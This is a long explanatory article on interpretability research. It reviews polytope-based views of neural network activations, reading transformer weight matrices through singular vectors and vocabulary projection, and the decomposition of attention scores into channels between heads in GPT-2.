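The first is interference between features in superposition, which the network relies on thresholds to suppress. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars if its threshold is high enough that it fires only when A and B are both active. A list of directions without the thresholds would not explain how the network distinguishes a car from a clock.

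The other difficulty is scale. When the researchers multiplied a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by a growing factor, the predicted class changed even though the direction had not. An image of a cougar became a cheetah. They concede that the new class is often related to the old one, which is a point in favour of directions. They also agree with the objection that a network should not have to cope with activations far outside their usual range. But then the directions view needs to say within what range a direction keeps its meaning, and it offers no way to find out. (Language models complicate this argument, because layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block.)

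Polytopes supply such a range because the map inside each one is affine, so adding a fixed amount of a direction always changes the output in the same way. To describe a hidden layer, a researcher treats its activations as the input and lists which neurons are on from that layer up to some later one. The resulting code identifies a polytope in the hidden layer's space and records an activation's path through the later neurons.

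A single polytope is much too small to be a useful unit, so the proposal depends on neighbouring polytopes behaving alike. Two polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one digit. In a network with one hidden layer, the matrix A is the sum of uᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on, where wᵢ holds the neuron's input weights and uᵢ its output weights. Switching one neuron on adds one term to the sum. This is a drastic change in the two-neuron example, where the second neuron adds −2(1, 1) to a template of (1, 0), but one term usually matters little in a layer with thousands of neurons. Black and colleagues therefore expect the Hamming distance between two codes, the number of digits in which they differ, to track the difference between the two maps on average, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights. They suggest a way to measure the difference between maps, but they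 rest the claim on this argument.

On this view a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. The proposal modifies the directions view more than it replaces it, because vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions. It led to three predictions:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several regions that have one meaning each.
- Polytope boundaries are denser between activations with different meanings than between activations with the same meaning.
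- When someone scales an activation, its meaning changes where the vector crosses densely packed boundaries.

### Do regions have single meanings?

To test the prediction about polysemantic directions, Black and colleagues looked for regions with one meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. For GPT-2, they used text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and treated each token as a separate point. They found that most clusters had a single meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters contained one kind of animal, and some clusters in later GPT-2 layers contained DNA strings or a particular emotional state.

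They then replaced the activations with spline codes and clustered these by Hamming distance. This also worked, which surprised them a little because a code records only whether each neuron is on. But each digit of a code constrains where the activation can lie, so thousands of digits together confine it to a small region. In early layers, the clusters gathered variants of a token, such as "http" and "https". In later layers, one cluster gathered different ways of referring to the patients in medical trials. Clusters based on codes from several layers responded to decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables. The meaning of a cluster was not always obvious, and they labelled one "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

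Polytopes are only an approximation for GPT-2 because its neurons use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = 0.5, this probability is about 0.69, so the neuron passes on about 69% of its input, but a spline code records only a 1. Black and colleagues point to later work by Balestriero and Baraniuk that handles such functions with probabilistic codes, where the output is a weighted average of several affine maps. Attention is a bigger problem because it brings in information from other tokens between one MLP and the next, so a code that covers several layers depends on more than one token's activation. Black and colleagues leave open how to extend polytopes to transformers.

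Even without these problems, the clusters would be weak evidence for polytopes. Black and colleagues acknowledge that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so any small enough region should have one meaning, and any algorithm that groups nearby points should find such clusters. The clusters should also appear if activations are sums of feature directions, because two texts that contain the same features in similar amounts would then have nearby activations.

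Neel Nanda, who later replicated Anthropic's SAE study, raised a related objection when the paper came out. The researchers had clustered whole activation vectors, which shows that a model places similar examples close together, but not that one polysemantic direction crosses several meaningful regions. To show that, they would have needed to measure how far each activation extends along a single direction and check whether different ranges correspond to different meanings. For example, the paper shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If noses activated it moderately and poles strongly, with few examples in between, that would be hard to explain with directions alone.

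The paper comes closest to testing whether a direction's meaning changes with strength in a check that uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation as a sum of a few non-negative directions in non-negative amounts. The researchers used NMF to find 64 directions in the layer-4 MLP activations of GPT-2 small. Separately, they clustered the same layer's spline codes and labelled each cluster. They then checked which clusters contained the activations best aligned with each NMF direction. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so if a direction had one meaning at low strength and another at high strength, and both occurred in the data, examples from unrelated clusters should have appeared together.

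The NMF directions were largely monosemantic, and the same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes of a layer. This result counts against a strong form of the polytope view they had described, in which even these directions might change meaning from region to region. However, the check is small for a layer with 3,072 neurons, and NMF tends to pick out the most prominent patterns, so a rarer feature might behave differently. The histograms also leave out the smallest clusters and all but the best-aligned activations.

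### Boundaries between image classes

We might expect more boundaries between different meanings for two reasons. First, if thresholds suppress interference, the network should place them between overlapping feature directions. Second, a classifier has to separate classes that no single hyperplane can separate, and ReLUs can do this by folding the space. Suppose one class contains the numbers between −1 and 1 and another contains the numbers outside this range. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) folds the number line at zero, and a threshold at 1 then separates the classes. But the fold lies in the middle of the inner class, so a boundary can help to distinguish two classes without lying between them. The prediction is therefore plausible but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

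Black and colleagues tested it on inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1 whose activations have 40,768 dimensions. They first mapped the boundaries on a flat slice through the activations for a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, but there were too many boundaries for any difference between classes to show. So they calculated the boundary density for each pair of images by dividing the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two activation vectors. They divided by distance because images of different classes also produce activations that are further apart, and a longer line would cross more boundaries even at the same density.

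The density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was highly statistically significant (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶) but small, and the researchers had to start their chart's vertical axis at 80% of the average to make it visible. With many pairs of images, even a slight difference can produce a large t value. The difference grew in layers closer to the output, where one would expect activations to reflect the class more directly. For example, two pictures of dogs may share few lines and curves, but both contain fur and a dog's face.

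The difference was absent in an untrained network, which shows that training arranges the boundaries in a way that is related to the classes. This control is useful, and Heap and colleagues found that the automated description scores of SAE entries often fail it. The result doesn't show that regions are better units than directions, though. Images of different classes contain different features, which switch on different neurons in later layers, so a supporter of directions would also expect their codes to differ more.

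Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activation to another's and estimated the boundary density along the path. In an example from inception3a, an earlier layer, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the network's prediction passed through several other classes. They call this trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 such paths, the density rose around the midpoint in the earlier layers, which they took as a sign that the path had left the range of typical activations. In the later layers, it fell and the curve flattened.

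### The shell around the origin

The prediction about scaling was the least successful. Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. To test this, they scaled activations in inception3a up and down and recorded the boundary density and the network's score for each class. When they scaled an activation down, they did find a sharp peak in density, about halfway to the origin. When they scaled it up, the density kept falling, yet the predicted class still changed in many places.

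The peak appeared in every direction they tried, as if a shell of densely packed boundaries surrounded the origin. It was absent in untrained networks but present for activations made of random noise. Black and colleagues were unsure of the cause but suspected it involves how volume is distributed in high-dimensional spaces. They concluded that polytope boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even this conclusion seems too strong, since the peak also appears for random noise and so can't be used to learn much about any particular feature.

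In the two-neuron network, the predicted class can change without the input crossing a polytope boundary. Scale the input (0.4, 0.4) by a factor s. Its coordinates sum to 0.8s, so it crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 at s = 1.25. Beyond this point the output is 2 − 1.2s, which stays positive until s ≈ 1.67, well inside region 11, and then turns negative. The class changes there because the map is affine, so its constant matters most when the input is short and its slope matters most when the input is long. In a single layer, a straight line from the origin crosses each neuron's boundary at most once, so beyond some point it crosses no more. Since the class can still change within a polytope, boundaries alone can't define the range in which a direction is valid.

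### Regions and separable features

The proposal's most serious weakness, which Black and colleagues acknowledge, is that groups of polytopes don't divide a network into components that a researcher can understand independently. A cluster of activations from French legal questions may have a clear meaning, but that meaning combines "French", "law" and "question". English legal questions and French legal statements would each need their own cluster. Every combination of features could need its own cluster, and the method wouldn't reveal which clusters share the feature "French".

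Black and colleagues made the same point by comparing finding N clusters to learning a dictionary of N directions, only one of which may be active at a time. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 would have the same restriction. They were unsure whether the benefits of the polytope view outweighed its drawbacks.

One reply in favor of polytopes is that even a perfect dictionary of feature directions wouldn't predict a layer's output unless one also knew which neurons each combination of features switches on. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.4, 0) gives an output of 0.4, and (0, 0.8) gives 0. The input (0.4, 0.8) gives 0, rather than the 0.4 it would give if the two effects added up, because together they push the second neuron over its threshold. When features interact in this way, a combination can behave like a feature of its own, and clustering combinations makes more sense. Black and colleagues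 acknowledge that one could ignore these interactions if interference between features were always negligible on real inputs, but their experiments don't settle how often it is. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues instead that the architecture of transformers makes directions with a stable meaning necessary.

The paper suggests looking for directions in the space of spline codes. A researcher would learn a large dictionary of patterns, each a set of neurons that tend to switch together, and describe each code as a combination of several patterns instead of assigning it to one cluster. French legal questions could then share one pattern with other French texts and another with other legal texts. Since codes reflect the scale of an activation as well as its direction, and can cover several layers, such a dictionary might describe how the network processes a text as well as what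 it represents. But patterns are hard to add together because each neuron in a code is either on or off. If two patterns turn on the same neuron, it can't switch on twice, and if one turns it on and the other turns it off, the sum is undefined. The paper doesn't build such a dictionary. A more recent attempt to combine directions and regions, *From Directions to Regions* (2026), decomposes language model activations using their local geometry.

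## Reading MLP and attention-output weights through singular vectors

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black at Conjecture published a method that needs only a model's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders and clusters of polytopes both start from activations. Their post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, splits a weight matrix into its rank-one parts and lists the words associated with each. Black was also the lead author of the polytope paper earlier that year, but the new method is based on almost the opposite view of activation space.

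### Vocabulary projection

The word lists come from vocabulary projection, an older technique that multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix and sorts the tokens by score. A transformer applies this matrix to the final residual stream, but it can multiply any vector of the same length. The blogger nostalgebraist applied it in 2020 to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see what a model would predict if it stopped there. Geva and colleagues later applied it to weights, projecting an MLP neuron's column of W_out to see which tokens the neuron promotes. Dar and colleagues extended the idea to all the weights of the MLP and attention blocks.

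They also had some evidence that the readings are meaningful. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to recognise sentiment in film reviews, the changes in its weights projected onto words that express sentiment about films. They also used a shared vocabulary to translate the weights of a fine-tuned classifier into a model that had never learned the task. Without further training, the combination classified film reviews with 70% accuracy, which is better than guessing, but only in 30% of cases.

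*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes how to project both sides of an OV matrix onto the vocabulary, by multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. This gives a score for every pair of tokens, which measures how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries for each head, which is too many to read without summarising them.

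The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the technique's main limitation as its assumption that the model's inner states share a space with the output vocabulary. This assumption is more plausible for GPT-2 than for some other models, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

### From neurons to singular vectors

Millidge and Black tried Dar and colleagues' code and concluded that the published examples were "quite cherrypicked". Most neurons gave lists of unrelated tokens, as expected if neurons are polysemantic. So they applied the same projection to the singular vectors of weight matrices instead of to neurons. The singular vectors with the largest singular values are the directions on which a matrix acts most strongly, and they guessed that these would align with features that matter to the network.

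Other researchers had already used the singular value decomposition (SVD) to interpret weights. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) unfolds the weights of each layer of an image classifier into a matrix, decomposes it, and studies which images have activations that project strongly onto each singular vector. Unlike this method, which needs images, vocabulary projection labels a language model's singular vectors without any input.

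The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a matrix: the OV matrix of one attention head, or the W_in or W_out of one MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that live in the residual stream. For W_in these are the input directions, and for W_out the output directions. (The vectors on the other side have one entry per neuron.) Both sides of an OV matrix qualify, but Millidge and Black read only the output side.
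4. Multiply each of these vectors by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the matrix M from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), is the OV matrix of an attention head in a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and four tokens. M's output directions are (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score along (1, 3)/√10 | Score along (3, −1)/√10 |
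|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 2) | 2.21 | 0.32 |
| flame | (0, 2) | 1.90 | −0.63 |
| ice | (−1, −2) | −2.21 | −0.32 |
| the | (2, −1) | −0.32 | 2.21 |

A researcher would label the first direction "fire", and the second would look like a direction for common words. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the researcher also has to read the bottom of each list. The first direction has "ice" at the bottom, so the head pushes towards "fire" or "ice" depending on the sign of the input's projection onto the matching input direction.

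### Token lists in GPT-2

Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Some heads near the end of the network seemed to cover a broad subject, with a different aspect in each singular vector. In head 10 of layer 22, the second vector was about writing, the third and fourth were about recordings, the fifth and sixth were about newspapers, journals and reading, and the seventh was about social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 of the same layer covered countries, cities and other places, but one of its vectors was clearly about computer operating systems. Head 3's vectors had no common theme, but they had clear separate themes, such as cold, rain, the undead and dogs. Several of head 2's vectors were made up of punctuation, and others made no sense.

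The first vector was usually an exception, and tended to have the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. A reader of the post noticed "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon" among the rare ones, which later became known as very infrequent tokens. Davis Brown, who worked on the convolutional study, reported that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable in image classifiers too. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture that many classes share. The direction a matrix acts on most strongly may therefore often be one that nearly all inputs share, which makes it important to the network but not very informative.

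Opposite ends of one vector often had related meanings. One vector had words about hearing at one end and listening at the other, and another, in head 3 of layer 22, had fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggested that such pairs can share an axis with little interference because the two meanings seldom appear in the same text. The toy models of superposition stored features in opposite pairs for the same reason. Millidge and Black also expected to find matching pairs in the residual stream's activations, but had not checked.

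MLP layers mixed more subjects than attention heads did. Their singular vectors also stayed readable further down the ranking, past the 50th, but were mostly meaningless by about the 100th. Millidge and Black suggested that either the MLPs store little in the lower-ranked vectors or the projection can't show what they store. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) favours the second explanation. It compares the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the distribution expected from random matrices, and argues that the small ones carry learned structure too.

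As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no semantic structure. This shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't produce a sensible list when projected onto the vocabulary, so training must have turned the singular vectors towards directions that do.

The TransformerLens library includes a tool for repeating these readings, but according to its documentation, the results differ between devices because of numerical instability. This is a known problem when singular values are close together. The library's default settings also don't reproduce the original post very well, so the lists depend partly on how one prepares the weights.

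### Labels by hand and by GPT-3

Examples from a few heads could also be cherry-picked, so Millidge and Black spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, the first 40 singular vectors of W_in in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one meaning, and they rejected lists that clearly mixed several. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. It also varied with the vectors' rank. The first vector was rarely interpretable, the middle ones often were, and the share fell again towards the 40th.

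Labelling 50 directions by hand for every head of the same model would have taken about 100 hours, so they used GPT-3 instead. They framed the task as a verbal aptitude test that asked GPT-3 to name what a list of words had in common or answer that there was no shared meaning. Because GPT-3 tended to invent themes, they used mostly negative examples in the prompt and had it check each proposed theme in a "verifier" step. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps.

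Millidge and Black ran this test on the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. In all three models, roughly 70–80% of the directions passed. The share was again higher in later layers, often rising from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. But it didn't fall with rank. They call this disagreement with their hand labels "a major inconsistency" and don't explain it.

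The prompt explains part of the difference between GPT-3's results and the human labellers'. Its first example is a list of very common words and punctuation marks, including "the", "and" and "a", with the model answer "most of these words are prepositions". The first singular vector tends to produce this sort of list, so the prompt gave GPT-3 an example of accepting what the human labellers rejected. The verifier's examples were also lenient, accepting "most of these words are verbs" as a shared meaning. The scores may not decline at lower ranks because GPT-3 tends to invent themes, which would raise the scores most for directions with the fewest real themes. GPT-3's labels also stopped at the 30th direction, while the human labels continued to the 40th.

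The 70–80% is therefore hard to interpret. Millidge and Black had no correct answers to compare against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own. The same labellers didn't score neurons or random directions, so the percentage doesn't show how much better singular vectors are. The increase with depth is more trustworthy, because it appeared in both kinds of labelling.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It takes the top three singular vectors of each head's query, key, value and output matrices and treats the two ends of each vector as separate candidates, giving 12,288 candidates for a model with 512 heads. It then runs the model on five million tokens of text and has a language model describe each candidate from the 16 passages that activate it most. Each description is scored on how well it can be used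 to distinguish 8 activating passages from 20 random ones. This method requires running the model, but it tests the description against text instead of relying on whether a list of tokens looks coherent.

### Finding and deleting a direction

If each singular vector has a meaning in words, a researcher should be able to start from the words and find the vector. Millidge and Black converted a query, such as a set of words about fire, into a vector in the residual stream. They then computed its cosine similarity with every singular vector in the weights they searched, and treated anything above 0.15 as a match. The search found the fire direction in layer 22, and also found directions for ice and rain with strongly negative similarities.

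The conversion loses a lot. Even when they used a singular vector's own top tokens as the query, the query's cosine similarity with that vector was only about 0.5. They weren't sure why and thought a better similarity measure might help. But a cosine of 0.5 means the query accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length, so the top tokens may suggest a convincing name for a singular vector without describing most of it.

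The other application is editing. Because the SVD writes a matrix as a sum, subtracting one term deletes one direction and leaves the other terms alone:

M̂ = M − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In the four-token example, the input (2, 0) produces the output (6, 8), which gives "fire" a score of 22, "ice" −22 and "the" 4. Deleting the first part changes the output to (3, −1) and the scores to 1, −1 and 7. The head's score gap between "fire" and "ice" therefore falls from 44 to 2.

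Millidge and Black tried this on head 3 of layer 22 with a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire". Deleting the fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other vectors from the same head. Deleting the vector they had labelled "ice" raised the log-probability of "fire". This is the best evidence in the post, because it measures what the model does and both effects went in the direction expected from the labels.

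The test is also small, covering one head near the end of the model with a prompt chosen to suit it. Millidge and Black add that deleting one part rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, since many layers seem to do similar processing at once. Readers proposed more demanding tests. One was to remove every output direction related to fire from the direct path to the output, then measure how much worse the model gets at predicting "fire" when it is the next word. Another was to delete all the unreadable directions, or all the readable ones, and see what the model can still do. Millidge and Black liked the first idea but suspected that the second would do too much damage. If the model kept most of its ability without the readable directions, the method would have found only a minor part of what the weights do.

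### Early layers and QK matrices

Singular vectors are harder to interpret in earlier layers. In GPT-2 medium, most were uninterpretable from about layer 5 down. The readable ones there were often about word endings, punctuation or halves of words that the tokeniser had split. *Traveling Words* (2023) repeated the analysis on OV matrices, reading both sides of each, and found the same trend. It reports no interpretable heads in layer 0, one in layer 5 (about politics and chemistry), and all but three of the heads in layer 11.

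*VISIT* (2023) found a similar pattern in activations. It projected the outputs of attention heads onto the vocabulary and compared their top tokens with those of the whole attention block. Agreement increased with depth, apart from some drop in the last layers. There was no agreement before multiplication by the head's output matrix W_O, when a head's values are still in a separate space.

A likely reason is that early layers write mainly for later layers. A direction that marks a token as the second half of a split word can be vital to layer 8 without raising the score of any particular token, and the unembedding matrix would then produce a meaningless list for it. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well vocabulary projections predict a direction's effect in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They added a direction to a layer's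 output, recorded how the scores of all tokens changed, and calculated the rank correlation between those changes and the direction's vocabulary projection. If the projection predicted the effect exactly, the correlation would be 1.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
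| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early MLPs, then, we can learn almost nothing from the token list about how a direction affects the output. The high figure for the last MLP is less impressive than it looks, because only a normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer. The test used directions from a variant of the SVD and at most eight short texts per direction, but the weakness in early layers comes from the projection, so it would affect any direction.

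Millidge and Black also never succeeded in interpreting QK matrices, at any depth. They suspect these matrices do mostly syntactic work. Induction heads, for example, attend to a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, whatever that token is. A matrix that matches tokens by position or relation need not favour particular words, so its token lists would look random even if the head worked perfectly.

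### From a readable list to a computation

Even in late layers, a clear list of tokens doesn't guarantee that the network uses the direction. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives a counterexample. On the direct path through the residual stream from the token "IN" to the output, the largest weight raises the score of "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The note attributes the weight to superposition in the weights, where tokens have to share a limited number of dimensions and some end up connected by accident. Anyone reading the weights alone would mistake this connection for something the model had learned.

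One can at least check whether a matrix's singular vectors matter on real text. Manvi and Tajreen measured what share of an MLP's output, by squared length, lies along each of its top singular vectors, and subtracted the share for a random direction. In layer 12, the average was 0.015 for an SVD of the whole matrix and 0.122 for their own variant, which splits the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block separately. They conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises the layer poorly.

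The averages are misleading, though. With the default settings, the comparison uses 36 vectors of each kind. Singular vectors of one matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can add up to at most 1 and can't average more than 1/36, or about 0.028. An average of 0.015 means that 36 vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions together hold about 54% of what the MLP writes. The vectors from separate blocks may overlap, and their shares add up to 4.4, so that total must count much of the same output several times. By this measure, the ordinary singular vectors do rather well. But one or two directions that nearly every token uses, like the frequency direction in GPT-2, could account for a large share, and the measurement doesn't show whether anyone could interpret the rest.

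Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, directly tested whether token readings predict behaviour, using the weights of single neurons instead of singular vectors. For each neuron, their method searches for directions close to its weight vector whose token scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far from the rest. It then masks those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. A language model describes each direction from its top tokens and texts that activate it, then writes 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that don't. The description passes if the neuron responds significantly more to the texts that fit.

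Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for random ones. On Gemma-2, they also tried taking the neuron's top tokens, masking them and taking the next ones, which did no better than chance and sometimes worse. A neuron isn't a singular vector, so this failure may not apply to Millidge and Black's labels, which also came from plain lists of top tokens. But it shows that such a list can be a poor guide to what a component responds to, even when the vocabulary is the right place to look.

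MLPs pose a further difficulty that OV matrices don't, because the activation function comes between W_in and W_out. Two texts may contain the same amount of a "politics" direction and still activate different neurons because of whatever else is in them. Reading W_in therefore shows what the layer is sensitive to but not what it does in response. Manvi and Tajreen had a version of this problem with one of the input matrices in Gemma's MLPs, which failed their tests until they scaled each neuron's weights by how open its gate was, on average, on real text. They could measure that average only by running the model.

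Millidge and Black were asked how the SVD method fits with the polytope view. They answered that it doesn't, because the method assumes purely linear directions, and said they were trying several perspectives without being committed to any. In defence of linear methods, they pointed out that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through linear maps, so such methods should find a good deal there. But they also noted that some of their singular vectors clearly had several meanings, which is a problem for the idea that every direction the SVD returns is a feature.

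### Readable dimensions from word counts

A commenter on the post raised a different worry, which applies even if every list is perfectly readable. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, uses no neural network. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, reduces the weight of very common words, and takes the SVD of the resulting table. The resulting dimensions are often interpretable, at least after a further rotation, and the commenter recalled that both ends of a dimension can have a meaning, sometimes as a pair of opposites. If counting words is enough to get clusters like "newspapers" or "fire and ice", finding them in GPT-2's weights is weak evidence about how GPT-2 processes text.

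Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, gives an example much closer to the post, although he doesn't draw this conclusion from it. He applied the SVD to the unembedding matrix alone, not to any attention head or MLP, and listed the top tokens of each singular vector. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the first vector had punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the", and later ones had vocabulary from software engineering or formal specifications. In Gemma-2-2B, one vector had adverbs like "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably", and the most coherent ones had words printed with the long s of old English books.

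Vocabulary projection passes every direction through the unembedding matrix, which amplifies some directions more than others. In Gemma-2-2B, the matrix's largest singular value is 3.8 times the second, so a component along the first axis affects the token scores almost four times as much as an equal component along the second. A layer's singular vector that aligns with the unembedding's main axes will therefore give a list of related tokens, but those axes may only reflect which words occur in similar texts. The random matrices in Millidge and Black's control don't rule this out, because their singular vectors aren't expected to align with the main axes. A better control would use random directions that align with those axes as much as the real singular vectors do, and test whether people find the resulting lists any harder to label.

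The commenter wasn't sure what the comparison implied. It might mean that people should be slow to speak of "semantic processing", or that much of what they call semantic processing, in humans as well, consists of fairly simple statistical associations. Millidge and Black had described many clusters in the earlier layers as "association clusters", such as words that tend to appear in sports articles. The commenter thought latent semantic analysis might pick up these clusters, while later layers might do something less superficial. Under either reading, the fire experiment matters more than the lists, because a dimension in a table of word counts can look just as meaningful, but deleting it doesn't change what a model predicts. The method needs many more experiments like the fire one, on heads and prompts that nobody picked in advance.

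Researchers have kept using singular vectors to interpret weights. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines the singular vectors of attention heads that seem to support factual answers in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* develop the approach for the image-and-text model CLIP and for MLPs.

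## Singular vectors in the weights that set attention

Millidge and Black could not interpret QK matrices from token lists. Other researchers have made more progress by examining which parts of the matrix produce the attention score for a particular pair of tokens.

### Splitting an attention score

As the first section explained, each part of a QK matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) contributes one term to the attention score. If r is the vector at the token a head is updating and s the vector at a token it might attend to, the score is

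rᵀW_QK s = (r·u₁)σ₁(v₁·s) + (r·u₂)σ₂(v₂·s) + …

A term is large only if r has a large component along u_k and s has a large component along v_k, so a term with a small singular value can dominate the score.

Suppose the matrix M from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), is a QK matrix, and take r = (3, 0) and s = (2, −1).

| Part | r·u | σ | v·s | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
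| 1 | 0.95 | 6.71 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 13.5 |

The score is 18, and three quarters of it comes from the second part, which makes up only 10% of the matrix by squared size. With r = (1, 3) and s = (1, 1), the score is 30 and all of it comes from the first part. Which parts matter therefore depends on the tokens, and we can't find out by ranking the singular values.

### Channels between heads

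Most of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which uses sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. The model has to continue with the name that has appeared only once. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 small do this. In their circuit (a set of components that together perform a task), duplicate-token heads detect that one name occurs twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and mover heads copy the other name to the output. Heads are named by layer and number, counting from zero, so 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8.

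Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how an inhibition head's signal reaches a mover head through a residual stream that every other head also writes to. They started from the composition score, an older measure of how far one matrix writes into the directions another reads:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ belongs to the earlier head, W₂ to the later one, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. On whole heads in GPT-2, the score was too noisy to use, because pairs that work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. When each rank-one part from the SVD of the earlier head's OV matrix was scored separately against the later head, one part of inhibition head 8.6 stood out, with a score for mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant part, and duplicate-token head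 3.0 had two parts through which it influenced the inhibition heads. The method found no such channel between a previous-token head and an induction head, where the earlier head affects the contents of the later head's keys.

To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted the dominant part of one inhibition head at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. This difference generally fell by 7–14%, though deleting the part from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the dominant part of each inhibition head, the difference averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. When they kept only the part with the largest singular value, the average was 0.04.

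The channel seems to carry a position rather than a name. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the dominant part's output vector, the size and sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. They also built a "laundry list" task. The prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Setting three inhibition parts to suit the position of the answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the setting, so this shows that the channel controls the selection, but not that the model could set it correctly by itself.

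They also copied the channel's contents between pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. This reduced the average gap between the two names' output scores by 97.5%, but the other name came out ahead in only 35% of cases. With a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose, it did so in 45.1%. The singular vectors therefore do fairly well for directions that come from the weights alone, although they don't capture everything that decides the answer.

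### Tracing signals through a model

Merullo and colleagues used an existing circuit to choose which heads to compare. Their score also doesn't depend on the input, so it can show that two heads could communicate but not which parts they use on a given text. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) calculated the terms of the attention score on actual prompts, for cases where a head in GPT-2 small puts more than half its attention on one token.

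They separated the terms into signal and noise, defining noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise. The signal is 9 + 4 = 13, close to the full score of 12. In GPT-2, the signal usually had 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. They call this sparse decomposition, and they found it on ordinary texts as well as IOI prompts.

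A small count is weaker evidence than it seems. If we draw 64 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and their total is positive, the three largest are typically enough to match it, because the negative numbers cancel most of the positive ones. The count does vary sensibly between heads. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one term, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as we would expect if it compares two tokens in every respect. Each head also tended to use the same terms across 256 prompts, but those prompts came from only 15 templates, and similar inputs would give similar terms in any basis.

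The tracing results are better evidence. For each signal term, Franco and Crovella measured how much every earlier head had written along u_k at the attending token and along v_k at the attended one. They kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70% of the total and repeated the process from those heads. This method runs the model once per prompt, while most earlier methods also need altered prompts for comparison. Of the heads in the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the 2022 circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads. Tracing with all 64 terms, rather than only the signal terms, gave unusable results.

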